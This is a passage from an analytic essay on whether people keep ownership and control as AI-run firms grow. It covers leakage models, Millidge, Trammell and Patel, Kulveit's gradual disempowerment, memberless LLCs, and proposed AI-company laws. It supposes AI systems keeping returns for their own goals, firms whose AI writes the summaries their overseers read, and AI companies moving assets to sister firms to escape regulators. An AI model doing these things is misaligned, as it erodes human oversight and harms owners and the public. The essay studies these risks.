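At founder-controlled companies, the overall result can obscure how outside shareholders voted. In 2024, a proposal for Meta to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation received about 17 percent of the vote. If Zuckerberg cast 60 percent of the votes, all against it, about 42 percent of the other votes were in favor. At Anthropic, a proposal could receive every vote cast by public shareholders and still fail if the founders used their special share against it.

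Savers may find it harder to make proposals at SpaceX than at companies such as Microsoft. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets some listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares. If SpaceX used this option, a saver with $50,000 of its stock would need to join with other shareholders to put a proposal about xAI on the ballot.

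## Whether savers' share of capital would shrink as AI-run firms grow

An AI-run firm can grow very large without reducing savers' share of the economy's capital. Suppose savers own every share of a firm worth $100 billion. The firm earns $10 billion and spends it on data centers instead of paying a dividend. The data centers add $10 billion to the value of the shares, so savers now own $110 billion of capital. If savers owned every firm and every firm did this for fifty years, savers would still own all of the firms, even if AI systems made all the business decisions.

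Savers' share of capital would shrink as AI-run firms grow only if something else also happened. Part of the return on savers' capital may end up as capital that AI systems control and households have no claim to. Savers may earn lower returns than other owners, or spend more of what they have. New firms may also create wealth in which savers have no stake.

New firms can greatly shrink savers' share of capital even when savers' existing investments do well. Suppose savers own the whole stock market at first, and each year new firms worth 2 percent of the market appear, owned by other people. Savers' share would halve in 35 years. Buying the new firms' shares later doesn't undo this, because savers pay full price for them and the founders keep the gain.

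Lower returns would shrink savers' share of capital at a similar speed. If savers earn 5 percent a year and other owners earn 7 percent, the ratio of savers' capital to other owners' capital halves in about 37 years.

### Leakage and spending

To see how fast leakage works, suppose that all capital earns the same return, g, each year and that everyone reinvests it. A fraction L of the return on household capital leaks to AI systems. Households that start the year with capital H end it with H(1 + (1 − L)g). Total capital grows by a factor of 1 + g, since the money that leaks is still capital. Households' share of the total therefore changes each year by a factor of

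(1 + (1 − L)g)/(1 + g)

If the leakage L is 1 percent and the return g is 5 percent, this factor is about 0.9995, and the share takes about 1,455 years to halve. With the same leakage and a return of 100 percent, it takes 138 years. If L is 20 percent and g is 30 percent, it takes 15 years.

Now suppose that nothing leaks, but households spend a fraction c of their capital each year while other owners reinvest everything. Households end the year with H(1 + g − c), while the same amount in other hands grows to H(1 + g). The ratio of household capital to other capital changes each year by a factor of

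(1 + g − c)/(1 + g)

If households spend 4 percent of their capital each year, the ratio halves in about 18 years if the annual return is 5 percent and about 22 years if it is 30 percent.

| Annual return | 1% leakage: share halves in | 20% leakage: share halves in | 4% spending: ratio halves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,455 years | 72 years | 18 years |
| 30% | 300 years | 15 years | 22 years |
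| 100% | 138 years | 7 years | 34 years |

Halving the ratio of household capital to all other capital cuts households' share by less than half. If households start with 90 percent of all capital, the ratio is 9 to 1, and halving it to 4.5 to 1 leaves them with 82 percent. If they spent 4 percent of their capital each year, their share would fall from 90 to 50 percent in about 57 years at an annual return of 5 percent, or about 70 years at 30 percent.

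Faster growth makes leakage worse because leakage is a percentage of the return. But it reduces the effect of spending, because households in this example base each year's spending on their capital at the start of the year. The more that capital grows during the year, the smaller the spending is relative to what they have at the end.

Growth does much more to preserve households' share of capital if they don't raise their spending as they get richer. At a 5 percent return, a household that starts with $1 million and spends $40,000 every year eventually has only about 20 percent as much as an owner who starts with the same amount and spends nothing. At a 30 percent return, it has about 87 percent as much.

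The table also shows that a very small leak has little effect. With 1 percent leakage, the economy would double about 102 times before households' share halved if the return were 5 percent, and 138 times if it were 100 percent. Leakage would seriously threaten households' share within a human lifetime only if AI systems kept a substantial part of the return.

### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that people would lose most of their share of capital even if they started out owning all of it and the change was peaceful. Millidge compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which controlled the political system and owned most of the capital of its time, which was farmland. Industrialization needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, so aristocrats seemed well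 placed to keep their position. Within one or two centuries, they had become minor players at best, even in many countries where the change was peaceful.

According to Millidge, industrialists who began with little overtook landowners partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories were riskier than land, but they earned more and could expand much further. AI could similarly make computing power, or AI systems themselves, much more valuable than most of what people own today.

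Millidge argues that nobody can really buy the whole economy, in reply to the objection that a landowner with something like an index fund would have owned factories too. An S&P 500 fund holds established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones, and even professional investors can't buy a piece of every startup in Silicon Valley. Some fast-growing firms also need very little outside money, so they may never sell shares that savers could buy. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits.

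Economists have modeled this problem without assuming that AI systems own anything. In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (2024), Gârleanu and Panageas describe an economy in which young firms displace old ones and a few young innovators receive most of the gains. A 2017 version of the paper says that investors with little exposure to successful new firms may end up with a smaller fraction of all investment income. Savers in index funds fit that description when a company's value rises many times over before it lists, as Anthropic's has. Their indirect stakes through companies such as Amazon partly offset this.

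Millidge also thinks investors can't capture the whole return on a technology they don't understand. Feudal landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that left the tenant with almost nothing. They knew much less about what a factory on the same land would earn, which let the industrialist keep more.

Lenders to AI-run firms could face the same difficulty. Suppose two firms without human owners each want to borrow $100. One would earn $12 with the money and the other $20, but lenders can't tell which is which and have no other use for their money. They would earn $20 by charging $20 in interest, since only the better firm would borrow, and $24 by charging $12, since both would. So they charge $12, and the better firm keeps $8 of the $32 that the loans produce, a leakage of 25 percent.

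Shareholders are better protected than lenders, because any unexpected profit belongs to them. They can still lose in this way when a firm first sells shares, if its founders know its prospects better than investors do and keep too large a stake. So Millidge's argument applies more to loans and young firms than to the established companies that make up most of an index fund.

The essay's final argument about ownership is that growth dilutes existing owners' share. If they lose even 1 percent of new value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share keeps falling, and faster growth makes the rounds come sooner. But if their share falls by 1 percent a round, it takes 69 rounds to halve. Millidge's prediction that the original owners lose nearly all their economic power within a few generations requires much larger losses. Millidge estimates that existing owners today probably receive less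 than half of new value. If they received half and the annual return were 5 percent, their share would halve in 29 years. The essay gives no data for that estimate, and the newcomers who receive the rest of the new value today are people.

This is also the main weakness in the comparison with the aristocracy. Industrialists could own factories and had their own ambitions. If landowners' servants had built the steel mills and handed over all the profits, the aristocracy might have remained dominant. AI systems that faithfully served their owners would be more like those servants than like industrialists.

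Millidge grants that companies have little commercial reason to build AI agents that pursue long-term goals of their own, but expects some to appear anyway through mistakes, deliberate creation by hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy. Owners might also permit some leakage because it is profitable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the human owner of a successful AI-run corporation might reward the AI by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. If that reward equalled a fifth of profits and the AI reinvested it all, leakage would be 20 percent.

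Millidge proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. Businesses could still use AI agents for limited tasks under human instructions.

### Rich and patient owners

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect people to keep owning capital, but expect ownership to become increasingly concentrated. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Critics replied that this process had historically corrected itself. When the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose, because hammers become less valuable when there aren't enough workers to use them, and workers become more valuable when hammers are plentiful.

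Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past but think AI could end this correction. If robots can do the work themselves, adding more of them can be useful without more people to operate them. Capital could then keep accumulating without its return falling much, and nearly all income could eventually go to its owners.

Ownership is already much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. They also point out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. An ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of computers or robots, so its owner would gain much less from automation than someone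 who owns shares.

If everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and rate of return, and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would eventually stop rising, but the Gini coefficient for income might by then be around 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The rich are likely to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies. Suppose an ordinary saver earns 5 percent on capital and spends 4 percent of it each year, while a rich investor earns 7 percent and spends almost nothing. The saver's wealth relative to the investor's then halves every 12 years.

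Wages currently give people without much capital a way to catch up. Young workers save part of their pay, and poor countries grow quickly by giving their workers better equipment and methods. Neither would work if labor lost its value, and a person's place in the wealth distribution would depend mostly on inheritance. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the money. American foundations usually have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

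Most capital would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved nearly everything, took a suitable amount of risk and made their heirs do the same. Trammell and Patel describe that amount with the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Investors who take much less risk fall behind, and those who take much more will probably go bust.

New founders displace some old fortunes today. Trammell and Patel think this turnover would end once AI systems start the new companies, because people would own those systems and pass them on to their heirs. Millidge instead expects the AI systems to keep some of the gains themselves, as human founders do. In both essays, ordinary savers' share of capital would shrink.

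Savers' share of capital could shrink even if people keep their jobs. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo use a model to show that automation can increase inequality by raising the returns to wealth. In the model, automation also makes wages, and therefore incomes at the bottom, more likely to stagnate.

### Whether wages would disappear

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that labor's share would fall to zero. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop at 70 or 80 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if there were no task for which it made sense to employ a person, or if capital kept growing forever.

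Capital grows only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and make people willing to save instead of spend. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps coming out. Albrecht considers a loss of 30 percent a year plausible and assumes that savers require another 3 percent to delay spending. Each additional machine would then have to earn 33 percent a year, no matter how many machines already existed.

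This matters because most savers build up capital from their pay. The insurance claims processor with a $60,000 salary and a $100,000 index fund could add 6 percent to the fund each year by saving a tenth of that pay. If the job disappears and the processor withdraws $60,000 a year from the fund, the money runs out in the third year, even at a 30 percent return. Living on the returns alone would require a fund of $200,000 at a 30 percent return, or $1.2 million at 5 percent.

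Albrecht's argument is less reassuring about unequal ownership of capital. Albrecht measures inequality by how income divides between workers and owners, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. Even if capital's share of income stopped rising at 70 percent, most of that share would still go to the people with the most capital, and they could still save more and earn higher returns than everyone else.

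Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but rejects the assumption that people will remain the main owners. Mowshowitz argues that AI systems instructed to seek the best returns would get them, so if they could own capital, they would end up with all of it. Denying them property, Mowshowitz adds, would make it very difficult for them to do business. It may be less difficult than that, because employees already buy and sell for companies without owning what they trade.

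### Taxes and public funds

A tax on capital can work like leakage in reverse. Suppose the government taxes the return on AI-controlled capital at a rate t and gives the money to households, who invest it. Households' share stops falling when the tax brings in as much as leaks out. In the leakage model, this happens when their share reaches

t/(t + L)

With 20 percent leakage, a 5 percent tax would stabilize households' share at a fifth of all capital, and a 20 percent tax at half. With 1 percent leakage, a 5 percent tax would keep it at 83 percent. These results depend on households saving the payments. If they spend them, 20 percent leakage slowly erodes their share even with a 20 percent tax.

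The tax can also offset households' ordinary spending. If nothing leaks and households spend 4 percent of their capital a year, a 20 percent tax on other owners' returns stabilizes households' share at 25 percent when capital earns 5 percent. When capital earns 30 percent, the same tax raises more than enough to cover the spending, and households' share grows.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare taxing capital to pay everyone an income with giving everyone a stake in the capital. Both could produce the same distribution of income, but under the tax a small group would still own the capital. That group would have reasons to hide it, move it abroad or oppose increases in the payments. Payments from a public stake would grow automatically with the capital. Growiec and colleagues say people shouldn't be able to sell their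 stakes or accumulate other people's, because ownership could otherwise become concentrated again.

One such proposal would require large firms to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal shares to everyone. A fund like this could reinvest most of its returns, so people as a group would spend their capital more slowly. It could also buy stakes in private companies that small savers can't invest in. Its shares could carry votes, unlike a cash payment.

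| Policy | What it would change in the models |
|---|---|
| Tax on AI-controlled capital, paid to households | slows the growth of AI-controlled capital; adds to household capital if households save the payments |
| Public fund with equal stakes | spreads ownership; can lower spending, raise savers' returns and give them a stake in new firms |
| Easier ways for small investors to pool money | narrows the gap in returns |
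| Minimum spending rule for large owners | makes them reinvest less |
| Tax on consumption, paid to households | changes shares among people but takes nothing from owners who never consume |

Trammell and Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, with particularly high rates on large inheritances. They also suggest the pooling and minimum spending rules in the table. Mowshowitz thinks a spending rule would cause huge waste and that it would be hard to define what counts as spending.

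Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes, and it would move faster if growth were fast. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax increase in one by making all new investments in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at 100 percent. They therefore consider international coordination essential.

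Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. People who expect a lower return after tax may spend their money instead of investing it. Firms then have less capital, their workers produce less and wages fall. This is a serious problem while most people depend on wages, but it would matter less if wages had mostly disappeared. AI systems that reinvest everything also might not respond to the tax by spending more. But Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a capital tax could slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend more directly on saving.

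All these policies need a government that answers to people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. A capital tax could therefore support people financially while making the government less dependent on them.

### Losing influence and becoming poor

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but have less and less influence over the economy. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

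In the leakage model, people can get much richer while losing influence. With 20 percent leakage and a return of 30 percent, household capital grows by 24 percent a year. After 15 years, it is about 25 times as large, but total capital is 51 times as large, so households' share has roughly halved. Households could buy far more of anything that firms can easily make more of. But if owners have influence in proportion to their capital, households would have about half as much influence over what the economy produces.

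Growiec and colleagues describe a similar outcome in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital. The AI systems' share approaches 100 percent, and they receive all the benefits of faster growth. People could therefore lose almost all their economic influence. Inequality among people may even fall after an initial rise, because the human part of the economy changes relatively little.

Mowshowitz cares more about how much people can consume than about how much others own, and would happily accept a thousand times today's wealth and no aging even if someone else owned galaxies. In a world that rich, a very small tax could support everyone in luxury. But Mowshowitz thinks people are often right to fear inequality because wealth brings power, and the tax would work only if people could still enforce it. Millidge expects people to live much better during the transition and to keep their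 political power longer than their economic power. The transition could last decades or centuries.

A falling share of capital can make people poor if they need things in limited supply. Suppose the price of land rises in line with total capital, to 51 times its starting level after 15 years. Household capital is only 25 times as large, so it buys about half as much land as before. The same could happen with energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for people if serving AI systems were more profitable. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

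Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models this danger mathematically. In the model, the value of human labor and the number of people both fall toward zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions holds: AI agents have no property rights, they have no use for the natural resources needed to make people's goods, or they need something that only human labor can help produce.

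A tax on land and other natural resources could protect people from some of these price increases. Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, the tax could also raise more money to share among people. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources currently account for at most about 5 percent of the world's income, which limits what such a tax could raise today. They expect that share to rise eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the planet.

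## Whether legal ownership would still bring control

Savers could keep all their shares in AI-run firms and still be unable to direct those firms, because shareholders' votes can have very little effect on who runs a company. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed this in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), a study of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They defined control as the actual power to choose a majority of the board. At 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth, nobody owned enough stock to do this, so the managers were in control. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of 1 percent of its stock.

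Managers kept control through proxy ballots sent by mail. A small shareholder who couldn't attend the annual meeting could either throw the ballot away or sign it over to a committee that management had chosen.

Shareholders seem to have lost less money from managers' control than one might expect. In *The Literature of Economics* (1983), George Stigler and Claire Friedland found that large companies of that period were about as profitable when managers controlled them as when they had a dominant owner. Managers still had to compete for customers, and courts still enforced shareholders' rights.

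In 1916, Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that the Ford Motor Company could expand and cut prices. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the stock, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends in 1919, but it let the expansion go ahead because judges "are not business experts". The court was more willing to protect the shareholders' claim to money than to give them a say in the business.

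### Slow owners and fast managers

Beren Millidge, who expects growth to dilute people's share of capital, argues that owners have little power over managers in any case. An investor may own shares in thousands of companies and can't follow each one as closely as its manager does. Much of what happens inside a company also depends on personal relationships and routines that outsiders can't see. Millidge says owners mostly prevent the worst abuses.

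AI could widen the gap between ownership and control. A firm made up of AI agents might coordinate better than a human workforce, take in more information and act faster, often in new industries its owners barely understand. Millidge therefore thinks people could permanently lose practical control while still owning most of the shares.

Suppose an AI-run firm makes 10,000 business decisions a day. A board that meets once a month would have about 300,000 decisions to review each time, and shareholders at the annual meeting would have 3.65 million. Both would have to rely on summaries, probably written by the firm's own AI systems.

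Owners could use AI too. In the earlier stewardship example, an index fund manager turned down a $2 million project because it would bring in only about $800,000 in extra fees. If AI cut the project's cost to $200,000, even a manager interested only in fees would go ahead. Cheaper analysis could therefore give savers better oversight than they have now, if their AI systems can examine the firm's original records and the firm can't easily fool those systems.

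### Income in His Majesty's name

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, debated this with the researcher Tom Davidson in the comments on Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit argued that even if AI systems do roughly what their developers want, institutions might collect income in people's name while the people have very little say in how it is collected or used.

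Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but now has almost no say over them. The authority collects more than £800 billion a year. The grant that pays for the king's official duties was about £132 million in 2025–26, less than 0.02 percent of that amount.

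Davidson replied that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds. Their own AI advisers could invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for clients today. Davidson thought this would fail only if the advisers were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued something quite different from what their clients wanted.

This is a good answer to the worry that people would earn poor returns because they can't keep up with AI investors, though it doesn't help people who have nothing to invest or who can't legally buy into the best companies. It is less convincing about control. Venture capitalists often get board seats because they put a lot of money into one small company. An adviser investing $50,000 can choose good shares but has no such bargaining power. Advisers could pool their clients' votes, but they would need to agree on what to ask for, and their clients might want different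 things.

The royal comparison also has problems. Another commenter pointed out that the English kings' loss of power was neither smooth nor unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. On this view, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere than like gradual disempowerment. Shareholders also have a personal legal claim to a company's profits, while the king has no such claim to tax revenue. The comparison fits a public fund better, since citizens would depend on officials to decide how much to pay out.

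Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about whom an institution's AI systems would serve. Kulveit expects them to serve the institution, and says that the person nominally in charge of a large company or state often serves it more than they control it. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't foresee the problem and change the systems' goals. A chief executive might well be able to do that, but the board could replace one whose changes made the company less profitable, and savers' own funds might vote to support the board.

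### Property rights after wages

A share is only worth something if a court will enforce the owner's rights. Kulveit argued that people in Britain and the United States think of property as secure because their governments protect it, so people who lived on capital would depend more on the state. Davidson accepted this point for people who would live on government payments, but asked why people living on capital would depend on the state more than they do now, since property already relies completely on enforcement.

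Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that wages limit the damage from losing property. People who lose their savings won't starve if they can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions might.

That answer shows that losing property would do more harm, but it doesn't show that it would happen more often. If the insurance claims processor with a $60,000 salary loses a $100,000 fund, the loss equals 20 months' pay. If someone without a job lives on the 5 percent return from a $1.2 million fund, losing the fund would take away their entire income of $60,000 a year.

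The danger could also grow if people came to live on dividends instead of wages. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on income tax needs them to keep working. People who live only on dividends have neither kind of leverage, although they can still vote and protest. Davidson's view seems right if governments stay as responsive to voters as they are now, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay that responsive if AI profits paid for most of the budget.

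Savers have lost their property or the use of it even in economies run by people. In 2008, Argentina's government took over the private retirement accounts of millions of workers, worth more than $20 billion, and promised them state pensions instead. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, foreign index funds still legally owned shares in Russian companies, and the companies kept operating, but sanctions and Russian restrictions stopped the funds from selling most of the shares or collecting the dividends. The index provider MSCI removed the shares from its indexes at a price of practically zero.

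### How a firm could have no human owners

Alexander's stockholder argument assumes that a chain of company ownership has to end with people, but the law allows several arrangements in which control, at least, does not end with them.

One is for companies to own each other, as in the earlier example of ten companies whose managers cast 90 percent of the votes. Two companies could do the same by each holding a majority of the other's shares. The economist Katsuhito Iwai showed that a larger group needs only small stakes. If twelve companies each hold 5 percent of each of the others, the group holds 55 percent of every company's shares. With 52 companies, stakes of 1 percent are enough for a majority.

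Some laws restrict companies that own shares in each other. France doesn't let a company own shares in another company that holds more than 10 percent of it. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, if one corporation holds a majority of the votes in a second, the second can't vote any shares it owns in the first. That rule stops two companies from controlling each other through majority stakes, but it might not apply to a large group of companies with small stakes in one another.

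Japanese companies held shares in each other for decades to protect their managers from takeovers and foreign investors, so even this arrangement benefited some people. According to VoxEU, these reciprocal stakes shrank after reforms about a decade ago, but companies replaced them with one-way holdings, where one company owns shares in another that owns none in return.

A second method might produce a company with no owners of any kind. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members:

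1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The software could then make contracts and own property through the company. It wouldn't need to be very intelligent, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses.

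The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's law, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that the same law allows an LLC to exist for a time without members, so the definition can't be a strict requirement. Virginia's law allows an LLC to begin with no members, and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. These readings of the statutes are plausible, but a court that found the result absurd might look for a reason to reject it.

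The founder could avoid the dispute by leaving two LLCs that own each other, or by appointing members who can't do anything. In one of Bayern's examples, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered around the world, and any change needs the approval of 990. Twenty members take a small payment to vote no on everything, though eleven would be enough to block any change. Bayern (2019), in a post on an Oxford law blog, asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

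One permissive state could be enough, because American states generally let the law of a company's home state govern its internal affairs. But a founder who leaves an LLC in this way gives up its money, including any later profits, so ordinary investors have little reason to do it. An eccentric billionaire might do it, as might a criminal who wanted to hide who was responsible for a scheme.

### New companies for AI agents

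Governments are also considering companies designed for AI managers. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but a draft law there would create an Artificial Intelligence Company, with AI agents as its legally recognized managers, and test the idea under state supervision. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. The bill had not reached the state legislature by mid-November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The bill would exempt from public disclosure many of the records that these companies give regulators, which could make the companies harder for outsiders to monitor.

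A bill that President Javier Milei sent to Argentina's Senate in May 2026 goes further and would allow "non-human" corporations run by AI agents or robots. These corporations could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). They would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, though it is unclear whom a company without human shareholders would name.

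A company with no people in charge may also be harder to punish. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who warn that nobody at such a company could go to prison. It could break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. If regulators took action against it, it could move its assets to newly created sister companies. At least four American states ban legal personhood for AI, but the bans might not help, because the company would be an ordinary legal person run by software.

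Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to play that role in name only, which is very close to what Bayern's thousand members do.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a different arrangement, in which AI systems run a company but the law requires identifiable people to own it. An owner who disliked what the company was doing could take its assets as dividends and close it, which would give a sole owner real control. Savers with tiny stakes in a listed company couldn't do the same, because under Delaware law the board normally has to propose closing a corporation before shareholders can vote on it.

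The article responds to the worry that such companies would gradually disempower people by arguing that the profits from automation will go to someone anyway. People could vote to tax these companies and share the money, or keep them out of critical industries. People's influence would then depend less on shares and more on government, and Kulveit worries about that dependence on government.

The table compares the main ways to remove ordinary shareholders' control.

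| Arrangement | Who has control | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that own each other | their managers | often lawful for small stakes; France and Delaware restrict some versions |
| LLC with no members | the operating agreement, and any software it names | disputed in the United States |
| Company governed by blockchain software | usually holders of digital tokens | recognized in Wyoming, Tennessee and the Marshall Islands |
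| Company controlled by a foundation | the foundation's board | common in Denmark; lawful in Germany; limited in the United States |
| Company with AI managers | AI agents, under any human owners | draft law in Delaware, bill in Argentina |

American tax law generally prevents a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. An exception added in 2018 covers some businesses that a foundation fully owns and that give all their profits to charity.

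### Companies owned by Danish foundations

Denmark offers the best evidence on how large companies behave when no ordinary shareholder controls them. Foundations there control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In this arrangement, a founder permanently gives shares to a foundation, which has no owners or members. The foundation's board follows the purposes in its charter and often chooses its own successors, much like the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

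In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if profits rise. Later work by Thomsen and others found that these companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also tended to pay employees somewhat better and keep them longer.

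These comparisons can't prove that foundation ownership caused the differences. Founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already stable and successful. The listed companies also have many ordinary shareholders, who can't outvote the foundation but can sell if they are unhappy.

The Danish results suggest that a company can do well, and treat its workers decently, without profit-seeking owners in control, but people still supervise the managers of these companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77 percent of its votes. In October 2025, the company's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, and the foundation's own chairman took over the board. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies did better when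 the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. That is a reason to doubt that an AI-run firm would do equally well with nobody outside it to supervise it.

Foundation ownership also gives savers little say. A foundation's charter sets out whose needs it serves, and the foundation spends its dividends accordingly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds a great deal of medical research, which may help more people than paying the same money to wealthy shareholders would. But a founder with stranger goals could write a very different charter.

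### Whether firms that pay nobody would win

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo thinks that competition could eliminate payments to human owners even if nobody intended it. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines extremely advanced AI in an economy where governments hardly interfere with markets. Companies grow by reinvesting their profits, so those that keep the most should come to dominate. In slightly simplified form, the profits that all firms together keep are

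F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is the value of what firms produce, wL is wages, K is capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and g is net taxes. The rate i covers dividends and interest paid to households. A firm with a lower i has more to reinvest, so Pueyo expects firms that pay households to lose to firms that have no effective owners or belong to other firms, until i falls to zero. In this view, people who live on the profits are like parasites, and their income is "an ecological anomaly".

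Suppose two firms both earn 10 percent a year on their capital. The first reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 percent a year. The second pays 40 percent of its profits to households and grows by 6 percent. If they start at the same size, the first is a little more than twice as large as the second after 20 years.

An ownerless firm would take much longer to dominate the economy. If it began with $1 billion and the economy's other firms together had $100 trillion, it would need about 310 years to catch up, or about 52 years with a return of 100 percent a year and the same payout rate. So the argument matters mostly if growth is explosive or many such firms start out large.

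The first firm also has to keep finding good investments. If it ran out of them and earned less than 6 percent as a result, it would grow more slowly than the firm that paid dividends. Human managers with too much spare cash often waste it on bad acquisitions. AI managers might be more careful, but they couldn't expand a battery company forever without new customers or new lines of business.

Firms that pay owners can also raise money by selling new shares. Ownerless firms can't, because investors buy shares in the expectation of being paid. The American insurers MetLife and Prudential, once owned by their policyholders, became shareholder-owned companies in 2000 and 2001, partly so that they could sell stock. This advantage may help households less than it seems, though. If a firm that pays dividends sold enough new shares to grow as fast as one that keeps all its profits, households as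 a group would have to spend all their dividends on the new shares, which would leave them with more shares but no extra money to spend.

Shareholders still own the profits a company reinvests, even if, like Amazon, it has never paid a dividend. Pueyo's outcome would require a company to keep its profits forever and households to lose their claim on them.

American hospitals are a rough test of Pueyo's argument. Nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders to pay and are mostly exempt from income tax, so they should have a decisive advantage if the argument applied today. Yet after decades of competition, about a quarter of American community hospitals are still for-profit. Danish foundations have also owned large companies since the 19th century without driving out investor-owned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the foundation-owned companies do pay dividends.

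None of these organizations had AI managers, so these examples don't rule out Pueyo's scenario, but they suggest that a firm's growth depends on much more than how little it pays its owners. The thought experiment also assumes that governments would let the process continue. In the two-firm example, a 40 percent tax on the profits of firms without human owners would cut their growth from 10 to 6 percent and remove their advantage. The United States already has a 20 percent tax on profits that some companies keep beyond the reasonable needs of their business, although it rarely affects large listed companies. Pueyo doubts that governments could impose strong enough rules, because they already compete with each other for business and will find it harder to resist companies as governments come to depend on the companies' software.
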